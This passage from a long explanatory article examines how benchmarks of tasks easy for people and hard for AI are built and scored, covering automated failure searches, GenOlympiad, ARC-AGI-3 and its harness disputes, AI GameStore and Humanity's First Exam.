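4. GPT-4o compares the family with the most similar ones so far, and the program keeps it only if GPT-4o considers it "interestingly new".
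5. The subject makes five attempts. The program records a success if it passes at least 60% of them and a failure otherwise, and adds the family to the collection that the scientist will see later.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 task families, each of which Lu and colleagues count as one task. The families covered 25 areas, from legal drafting to recipes. At the end, about a fifth of proposals still counted as new.

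GPT-4o solved most of its own tasks. The success rates for the 25 areas imply that it failed about 143 of them, or 11%. It failed 45% of the tasks in advanced mathematics and 30% of those in a group of puzzles, but none in legal drafting. The experiment cost $450, or 34 cents for each task kept and about $3 for each failure, before any check of whether the failures are real and whether people would find the tasks easy.

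### Three surprising failures

Lu and colleagues highlight several tasks that look trivial but that GPT-4o got wrong:

- Start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. GPT-4o answered 10, but the result is 12.
- Give the next three symbols of the pattern `#-##-##--`. GPT-4o gave eight symbols.
- Take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Reverse the order of the words, capitalize each word, then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o wrote "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The".

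The arithmetic error is clear. GPT-4o also failed the second task because it did not follow the request for three symbols, but the pattern may have more than one correct continuation.

The third failure is doubtful because the task doesn't say whether capitalization matters. After the second step, the sentence contains "Dog" and no longer contains "dog", so a program that followed the three steps literally would find nothing to replace and would give exactly GPT-4o's answer. Most people would probably write "Cat".

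Lu and colleagues selected these examples by hand. They had first asked people who had used language models which results surprised them, but those users chose about 37% of the tasks, too many to be a useful filter. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising didn't match the researchers' views either.

### How well the automatic judging agreed with people

In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's replies were correct, and the automatic judge's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and 1 is perfect agreement.

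The automatic judge was slightly too generous overall, and it was least reliable on the hardest tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder when people judged its answers, but barely changed when the automatic judge did. The judge also marked some correct answers as failures, including GPT-4o's solutions of 1 and −2.5 to the equation 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. A search for failures tends to collect errors like this, just as it collects defective questions.

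For every task, the scientist also had to estimate how difficult people would find it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the people in the survey gave their own ratings. But the system didn't aim for tasks with low ratings or discard those with high ones, and nobody in the survey had to solve a task. The ratings could serve as a first filter for tasks that people find easy, although a rating of "very easy" doesn't show that people would get the answer right.

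The tasks also depended on which model wrote them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the system kept 2,873 tasks, many about subjects like quantum biology or invented languages. One task was to create a language for the Resonants, a species that perceives the world by echolocation. The reply in the paper's appendix is about a different species, which communicates through the spin of electrons, yet the paper lists it as a success. This could be a mix-up in the appendix, but it also shows how hard such tasks are to grade. They are also far from the everyday questions that ordinary people could answer.

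### Tasks and models that evolve together

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to improve models as well as test them. Their program at Sakana AI combines the weights of existing small models into new ones, tests them on a set of tasks, and keeps models that are good at different things. Periodically, a larger model writes new tasks based on the old ones. If most of the models solve a task, the program prompts the larger model for a harder version, and if few do, for an easier one.

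The tasks seem sound. Three experts reviewed 47 of them and judged 97.8% to be correct, 68.9% to be unlike standard benchmarks and 37.8% to be creative. For 49 tasks from standard benchmarks, the last two figures were 10.2% and 6.1%. Evolving the tasks also helped the models, as groups of eight covered 3.62% more benchmark questions than groups evolved on a fixed set of tasks. A question counts as covered if at least one model in the group answers it correctly.

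However, this process removes the kind of task that a search for failures is meant to find. The task writer first tries to solve each new task itself, and the program later deletes any task that none of the models can solve. That rule makes sense for evolving models, since a task they all fail can't show which is better and may well be defective. But it also deletes sound tasks, including any that people would find easy. Dai and colleagues neither aim for such tasks nor test for them.

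### GenOlympiad starts from what a person would notice

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) came closer to making ease for people an objective. It tests models that generate images. One prompt is for a compass on a boat, with the needle pointing toward the setting sun. Models can draw a convincing boat and sunset, but the needle usually points the wrong way.

An agent based on Claude Opus 5 proposed about 1,600 ideas. Its instructions were to start from a real scene, such as a workplace, a street or a sports match, and then find a constraint that someone who does this work "would notice at a glance" if the picture violated it. Only then was it to assess whether the constraint was difficult for models. A person without special knowledge had to be able to tell a right picture from a wrong one, and the prompt was not allowed to contain the answer.

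The instructions also told the agent not to make tasks harder simply by adding objects, rows or decimal places, and to treat counting apples and counting pears as one task. Puzzle generators, by contrast, usually make tasks harder by increasing a size setting.

One of the finished prompts describes a football ground with a results board:

- Swifts 1, Otters 1
- Otters 2, Badgers 0

By the club's odd tradition, the captain of the bottom team celebrates while the top team's substitutes hold their heads in their hands. The prompt gives each team's shirt color but not the final table. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none. The celebrating captain should therefore wear the Badgers' purple, but models tend to have the winners celebrate instead.

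### Three tests of where the difficulty lies

A model could fail the football prompt for several reasons. It might miscalculate the table, or it might understand the table but be unable to draw losers who celebrate. The agent's instructions contain three tests to separate such causes:

1. Supply the withheld number. For the football prompt, this would mean giving the points totals. If the task becomes easy, it was a test of arithmetic.
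2. Reduce the count to five. Another prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. If models succeed with five dice, the difficulty was in the counting.
3. Make the unusual rule normal, for example by letting the top team celebrate. If models still fail, the difficulty isn't in the unusual rule.

These tests change one thing at a time, as a good experiment does. But they are instructions to the agent, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many ideas failed the tests or whether the agent's conclusions were right.

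Another experiment works like the first test. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures, so the language model could do the reasoning first. The share of pictures that met all the hard constraints rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a hidden calculation, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Many of the failures therefore came from working out what to draw, while the spatial failures came from something that rewriting didn't fix.

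### GenOlympiad's results

Hu and colleagues reduced the 1,600 ideas to 801 prompts, partly by removing those that five image models handled well. Claude Opus 5 also wrote a grading program for each prompt. A vision model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the relevant objects in the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die. Ordinary code then counts the boxes or adds up the numbers. If the vision model can't mark the objects reliably, that picture doesn't count toward the score.

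| System | All hard constraints met | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |

Language models that draw by writing code scored highest, though their pictures looked worse. Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best image model, and Nano Banana 2 scored only 12.4. Part of that gap may come from the selection, because the five models in the filter included Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2 on a second run, so the low scores aren't just bad luck.

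There is no human baseline, because the 41 people Hu and colleagues recruited answered questions about finished pictures and didn't try the tasks. Their answers led to the same pass or fail decision as the vision model's 95.3% of the time. On questions that needed marks on the picture, agreement was 91.5% with the marks and 68.4% without them. This is good evidence that the vision model answers questions about the pictures as people would. It doesn't show that the grading rules are right, because the researchers ran both sets of answers through the same grading code, and a mistake in that code would affect both results equally.

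A human baseline would also be hard to define. Most people can't draw a realistic football ground, although they could sketch one or describe who should be celebrating. So in GenOlympiad, "easy" means that people can easily judge the picture, which is a different skill from making it.

Even judging isn't always easy. Checking 23 dice takes much longer than a glance, and few people could check the answer to another prompt, which asks for a molecule's structure from a line of chemical notation. The agent's instructions included ease of judging as an objective, but the filter tested only whether models failed. Ease of judging is therefore still an assumption for any prompt in the finished benchmark that nobody has tried on people.

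### Can a model write tasks beyond its own understanding?

Li and colleagues warn that a model's ability limits how difficult the questions it writes can be, and the economics questions written without Wikipedia are evidence for this. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested the limit directly by asking models to write a question they would get wrong, along with its correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. Larger models did no better, but these results are from August 2025 and newer models may have improved.

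A model can meet this request, although it sounds contradictory. It could shuffle a long list and ask for the original order, or multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. In both cases the model starts with the answer and works toward the question, which is much easier than working from the question to the answer. None of the models tried anything like this.

Li and colleagues give the same reason why a model can write questions that are too hard for equally capable models. The model writing the questions may also have more time to think, or tools that the others lack. GPT-4o's arithmetic error is a small example. GPT-4o could write a task that it then failed because a model writing a task can have Python calculate the answer.

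Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. *UQ* (2025) compared three OpenAI reasoning models on 500 difficult academic questions. The ability to judge another model's answers improved faster from the weakest model to the strongest than the ability to answer the questions. A model might therefore be useful for checking answers to questions that it usually gets wrong.

These replies are less convincing for tasks that people find easy. Models often answer such tasks confidently and wrongly, and a model that makes the same mistake when writing the test will put it in the answer key. For example, a model that answers that people should walk to the car wash would write "walk" as the correct answer, and would probably approve it as a checker too. Access to Wikipedia is unlikely to correct the mistake. Either the question has to be built from a known answer, as with the program that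 draws tangled ropes, or a person has to supply the answer.

A test writer also has to think of the task. GenOlympiad's agent had help with this. The researchers gave it handwritten prompts that image models had failed, along with prompts that only looked hard. They also thought of the reversed football tradition and a compass whose needle points south. Claude then produced many more tasks, but people had already shown it what kinds of weakness to look for.

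A test may also favor the model that wrote it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write and grade translation tests, and the bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first. Part of this bias came from the grading and part from the test texts, which had the writing model's style even when the researchers asked for variety. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally do better on benchmarks they wrote themselves. A model's own tests may therefore miss some of its failures.

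AutoBencher didn't show this bias. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on questions GPT-4 wrote, and the two companies' models ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. One likely reason is that the answers came from documents and code instead of the judgment of the model writing the questions.

*Ask-E* (2026) tests models on how well they write questions. A model must write a question that one of two other models answers correctly and the other doesn't. Those two models can be weaker than the one being tested, so the method could still work when no stronger model exists to supervise it. But a question that both get wrong counts as a failure for the model that wrote it, even if almost any person could answer it.

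## ARC-AGI and AI GameStore: puzzles and games made by hand and by machine

People still think up the tasks in ARC-AGI, the best-known series of tests that are easy for people and hard for AI models. François Chollet made the first ARC-AGI puzzles by hand in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, employs game developers to make the newest version, and software checks what they build. AI GameStore, a 2026 project by researchers at MIT, Harvard and other universities, automates more of the work. A language model programs the games, but the ideas come from existing popular games.

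### Puzzles that take 30 seconds, then 300

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each grid up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and need no schooling, only basic notions such as what counts as an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help with new ones.

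ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps and combinations of rules. The new puzzles were harder for models, but they also took people longer. According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

Models have since caught up on both versions. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. Making language models larger hardly helped, but training them to reason before answering led to OpenAI's breakthrough with o3 in December 2024. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

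### Synthetic puzzles as training material

Programs can produce ARC-style puzzles in bulk. In 2024, Michael Hodel published re-arc, which contains a generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The generators can't invent new rules, but their output, like Reasoning Gym's, is useful for training.

A language model can invent new puzzle rules. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop in which a model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on its reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model would have seen so many kinds of puzzle that few in a hidden test would be new to it.

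The Foundation believes that this happened to both grid tests, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence is a single passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colors, but the prompt contained only the numbers and never named the test. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but weak evidence that synthetic puzzles raised its score, because Gemini could have learned the colors from the many things people have written about the test.

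The Foundation's contests give a better idea of how far special training can go. The winning team of 2025 used synthetic puzzles to train a model with four billion parameters, trained it further during the test, and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25%. Another entry, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small has little general ability, so its score probably comes from what it learned about this kind of puzzle. These results show that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer requires broad intelligence, though they don't show how companies trained their large models.

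### How the studio makes a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions, by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The Foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110, which are harder, for testing.

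A studio of developers made the games in four stages. A developer wrote down an idea for the others to review, then built a prototype and tested it on colleagues. Members of the public tested it next, and if enough of them solved it, the game was finished. Because games moved through these stages at different speeds, each developer usually worked on three or four at once. The studio found Unity, a commercial game engine, too slow for this work and replaced it with its own engine.

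Thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it, because games could not contain letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". They also had to differ from existing video games and from each other. To test whether two games were different enough, the studio checked whether one program could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

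Software did much of the checking. In one test, a program made up to 50,000 random moves to see whether it could win a level by chance. In another, it made up to a million, and the studio required that it win no level after the tutorial. A third run of a million moves looked for crashes and other rare faults. The studio also mapped each game as a graph, with positions as points and moves as lines between them, to estimate how often random play would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 tries. The first level of a game called ls20 exceeds this limit, at one in 355, but the studio accepts lucky wins in tutorials.

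These checks find levels that need no understanding, but a program that learns from its random moves can do better. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those first. The checks also can't show whether people find a game easy, so the studio needed a human panel.

### What the human panel could do

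ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a panel of 458 people, although the technical paper gives the number as 486. They came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. Nobody told them the games were for testing AI. They got the same brief instructions as the models and one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games, apparently to collect more $5 payments.

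About ten people tested each game, and the studio kept it only if at least two of them solved every level. When a game failed this test, the developers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised it. Testers tried 414 candidates, about three times the final 135, though some may have been revised versions of the same game. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes, longer than people took on ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

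Games that meet the two-person rule vary widely in difficulty. The last column below shows how far the median player got in each game, with players ranked by levels finished.

| Game | People who tried it | People who solved every level | Levels finished by the middle player |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6 of 6 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 6 of 6 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 2 of 6 |

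Everybody solved r11l, so it is easy in the ordinary sense. Only two of 14 people solved bp35, but four more stopped one level short. Most of its players evidently understood the game, even though they didn't finish it. Two people also solved sp80, but half of its players got no further than the second level. Sp80 was clearly harder than bp35, although the two look almost equally hard if we count only full solutions.

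Players solved every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. Only six games were fully solved by more than half of their players. If "easy" means that most people succeed, most of these games aren't easy, and the private games are harder still. Each game had so few players that its individual rate is rough, but the total is large enough to show that most attempts don't end in a full solution.

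### How the score counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't simply count the levels that a model solves. It compares the number of actions the model needed with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

The maximum is 115% according to the technical paper's text, although the formula printed there would allow 132%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished.

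Suppose a model solves the first three of a game's five levels, using twice as many actions as the baseline each time. It scores 25% on each of those levels. Their weights are 1, 2 and 3 out of a total of 15, so the model scores 10% for the game.

At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. The Foundation changed this after finding a level where players had to choose a path early without knowing which was shorter. Those who chose wrongly could not match a lucky player, however well they played afterward. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level. The Foundation also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

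### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

Some of these choices make people look better than they are. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on the whole panel's combined successes, whereas each model has to solve all the games alone. The baseline for a late level also comes only from the few people who got that far. A median player of sp80 who finished two levels without wasting a move would score at most 14% for the game.

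The published results list how many levels the ten best players of each public game finished, so we can roughly estimate how the panel would have scored. Even if those players had wasted no moves, they would have averaged only about 72%. Including everyone else could only lower that figure, so the average person on the panel would have scored well below 100%.

The scoring formula also hides some of what models can do. If all the games had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of each, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, exactly 0.5%. A model with such a score can make some progress in the games, but it either rarely gets past the beginning or does so very inefficiently.

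On the threshold, the Foundation replies that it claims only that ordinary people can solve every game without training. It notes that the panel was not selected for skill and that five or more people typically solved a game. Sixteen of the 25 public games were solved by at least five people. The Foundation says it squares the ratio because a model that used twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half the credit, which would blur the difference between efficient play and trial and error.

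That is a reasonable defense of a test of learning efficiency, but 100% is still not a fair estimate of what one person can do. Even so, the gap between people and models at launch was much too large for the scoring to explain. About half of the people who finished any given level matched or beat the baseline on it, while the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% overall.

### From under 1% to 100%

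The gap narrowed within months, though how much depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Foundation initially refused to use special harnesses for its official scores. It had found that one built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at zero on bp35. The Foundation concluded that a model's score with a harness designed around known games is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

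In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different objection after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material when it grew too long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Foundation replied that it avoided company-specific settings so that it could compare models fairly.

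ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from both the standard harness, which passes on only the notes that a model saves, and the "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows each model's best score.

| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | no data |
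| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | no data |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | no data |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no data |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This must refer to the runs with the adapter, because a model that did so well could not score only 62.7%. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. With the standard harness, more reasoning made the test cheaper, because Astra solved levels in fewer moves. The run at medium effort cost about $48,000 and scored 38.6%, while the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000.

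The adapter used for the 99.9% score lets the model remember its own reasoning, as people on the panel could remember theirs. It contains no strategy for the games, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits it with the score. The adapter therefore gives the fairer comparison for the question of whether AI can do what people can do. The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model copes when it must choose what to write down.

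Even with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% is probably better than the average person would do, since the panel averaged at most about 72% on the easier public games. Some of the models' progress could come from training on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3, a risk the Foundation warned about at launch. Gains from such training are harder to get on the private games, which use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, but they are still possible.

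The contest entries, which must run offline, are further behind. Faisal reports that the best entry scored 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

AI systems failed ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. ARC-AGI-3 took a studio and hundreds of paid testers to make, yet a model nearly reached the maximum score within six months. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people may not find that easy either, so the new test might move further from what people can easily do.

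AI systems also help explain failures. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game. Coding agents then compared the two models' recorded reasoning with these strategies and looked for common kinds of error.

### AI GameStore borrows its ideas

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapt games that people have already invented, which avoids the hardest part of the studio's work. They argue that people design games to practice skills they need in life, so a system that could learn any human game as well as a person would have something like general human intelligence. Their first 100 games are mostly casual, such as versions of Angry Birds and Water Sort, a puzzle in which players pour colored liquids between tubes.

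Language models do most of the production:

1. The researchers start with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam, an online store for computer games. They keep those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates how suitable each game is. It should take only a few minutes to play, produce a score, work in a web browser and require little special knowledge.
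3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 programs a new version from a description of the original. A language model then writes tests that simulate play, and fixes the bugs they reveal.
4. A person plays the result and describes in ordinary language what should change. The language model edits the code, and they repeat this until the person is satisfied.

The last step took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each, or less than ten minutes, but Ying and colleagues put the total at about 30 minutes per game. Their main text includes the machine's work in this figure, while an appendix describes all 30 minutes as human refinement. Either way, the person tries a game and points out its problems, which takes far less time than inventing and programming one.

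The 30 minutes don't include all the human work. Professional designers invented the original games, and thousands of customers had already shown that people could learn and enjoy them. Three of the researchers rated how much each finished game depends on seven abilities, such as memory and planning. Members of the human panel together spent about 21 minutes playing each game. ARC Prize recorded 428 hours of play by its own panel, or more than three hours for each game it kept.

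When a benchmark copies an existing game such as Angry Birds, models have probably read about the original, a problem the ARC-AGI-3 studio tried to avoid. Ying and colleagues argue that knowing the original doesn't reveal the layouts and controls of their version, and they keep 90 of the 100 games private. But general knowledge of the original should help more when the copy is more faithful. In a test on the ten public games, 25 people rated the mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the original's, compared with 16.8 for a randomly chosen other game.

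### How people and models scored

For the main comparison, 106 people recruited online each played ten random games for two minutes per game. Each game had about ten or eleven players, much like ARC Prize's panel, but nobody had to finish anything. The researchers set the median player's score to 100 and measured models against it. This shows how a model compares with a typical person, but not whether the task is easy. On average, people gave the games 59.3 out of 100 for how challenging they were.

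The models could not play in real time, so the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose its moves for the next second. Each of the seven models played every game three times.

| Model | Score (median person = 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 |
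| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 4.7 |

The differences among the top six were not statistically significant. On 30% to 40% of the games, all the models scored less than 1% of the median person's score. On most of the others they reached 10% to 30%, and on a few easy games they beat the median person. The claim in the paper's abstract that the best models score less than 10% of the human score on most games is therefore misleading.

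The totals also depend on how Ying and colleagues combined the results. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so very low scores pull it down sharply. To prevent a single zero from making the total zero, they raised every score below 1 to 1. If a model scored zero on 35 games and 20 on the other 65, its ordinary average would be 13, but its geometric mean would be 7.0, or 3.1 if the minimum were 0.1 instead of 1. The models were clearly far behind people, but the figure of "8% of human performance" depends partly on the formula.

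The models did about as badly on games that require little timing as on the rest, so slow reactions don't explain the gap. Some of their mistakes were basic. In the version of Water Sort, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different color, which the rules forbid. People made this mistake too, but soon stopped. In the version of Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or away from the targets.

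As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness may matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on the ten public games running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on them with the ordinary harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones have improved quickly at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. AI GameStore may also measure much the same thing as other tests, because its ranking of the seven models closely matched a general index of model ability, with a correlation of 0.94. Seven models are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, scores on the games should rise as models improve in general.

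Ying and colleagues plan to stay ahead of AI models by adding games. Each game takes 30 minutes to make, so a small team could make thousands in a few months. But more casual games won't help for long if models learn to play casual games in general, just as endless puzzles of one type didn't keep CAPTCHAs effective. Changing the rules might help more. As a trial, two students played 30 of the games and proposed a change to each, which a language model then programmed. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In the new version, the cat can leave its platform to chase the mouse, but only when it can see the mouse, so the player has to keep track of what the cat knows. The researchers did not include these versions in their tests of models.

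## Humanity's First Exam: hand-written questions screened by a panel of models

People write the questions for Humanity's First Exam, and trial runs on five models show which are worth keeping. This reverses the roles in AI GameStore, where language models build the games and people correct them. Google DeepMind released the exam on November 24, 2026, on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. It has 544 short prompts in 136 families of four, and its main score measures whether a model gets the same easy task right every time.

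### From viral posts to 321 questions

Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit in which people shared elementary mistakes by newly released models. The posts covered five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers left out image generation because they wanted text answers they could grade objectively.

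The researchers then gathered 500 pilot prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas turned out to be too broad, because one prompt often needed several skills and a wrong answer didn't show which was missing. So the researchers labeled the skills behind each prompt and clustered the labels into 23 narrow skills. These include manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring what they mean, and obeying an instruction that goes against a model's usual way of answering.

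The pilot supplied the categories, but the researchers wrote new questions for the exam, since models may have seen the viral ones in training. Each new question, or seed, had to meet three requirements:

1. It targets a single skill.
2. At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the runs took place in May and June 2026.
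3. It passes a review for "virality", with three yes-or-no tags. Simplicity means that the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means that people can solve it with common sense or perception. Shock value means that the failure looks absurd in a model with such abilities.

The process produced 321 seeds.

The first requirement is hard to meet. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The exam classifies it as color identification, but the solver also has to separate the words, find the third letter in each of the five words, and keep the colors in order. A model that identifies every color correctly could still fail by miscounting letters.

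Selecting questions for shock value is odd, though it suits a test meant to get attention and excludes questions whose difficulty is obvious. It also excludes dull mistakes, such as copying a slightly wrong date from a form, which may matter more to someone using a model at work. The exam's scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks in general.

### What twenty tries let through

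Five models tried each seed question four times, so every seed had 20 chances to produce an error. If the tries were independent, a question that each of the five models got right 95% of the time would still pass the screen 64% of the time. One weak model is also enough to let a question through. A question that Flash-Lite, the smaller of Google's two models on the panel, got wrong half the time would pass 94% of the time even if the other four never missed it.

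This is a much looser form of adversarial filtering than HellaSwag's. It also differs from the screen for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the test of expert knowledge whose name Google's exam plays on. That screen rejected questions that models could answer. One advantage of the looser filter is that it keeps more of the sound questions, so defective ones make up a smaller share of those left.

The choice of screening models may have affected the ranking. Four of the five came from Google and Anthropic, and one from OpenAI. Phang and colleagues found that filtering lowers the scores of the filter model and its close relatives most. If newer models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than questions that are hard for GPT. OpenAI's models took the top two places, and they may simply be more reliable, but a panel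 with equal numbers from each company would have made the comparison fairer.

The five models used for screening are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model has a weakness that none of them shared, questions about that weakness had little chance of entering the exam.

### How four people did on the seeds

Only 136 of the 321 seeds became families, and three of the 23 skills disappeared, including analogical reasoning. A human check probably explains part of the loss. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each seed in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of four independent raters. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Even at that average, a few seeds would normally have had two wrong answers, so the three-of-four result looks like a condition for inclusion.

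So the exam, unlike many of the puzzle generators' tests, doesn't rely on reviewers' opinion that its questions are easy. But the raters' average of 90.8% is lower than one might expect for questions meant to make a failure look absurd. If that average covers the 136 final seeds, the raters gave 50 wrong answers out of 544. No seed can have had more than one wrong answer, so on 50 seeds, more than a third of the total, one of the four raters got the "elementary" question wrong.

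Four raters are also too few to establish that a particular question is easy. A question that only 70% of people can solve would pass a three-of-four rule about 65% of the time. If the same answers were used to select the seeds and to calculate the average, the average is somewhat too high, because the rule removed the questions on which these raters happened to do badly.

Each seed then received three variants, which Faisal says change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. He reports human results only for the seeds. The 408 variants may be just as easy for people, but a new layout could make a question harder without changing its logic, for example by hiding an object or putting two similar colors side by side.

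### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The main score is called family pass⁴ (the 4 is an exponent). It is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

family pass⁴ = p¹⁶

| Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.4% |
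| 99% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 72.4% |
| 96% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 18.5% |

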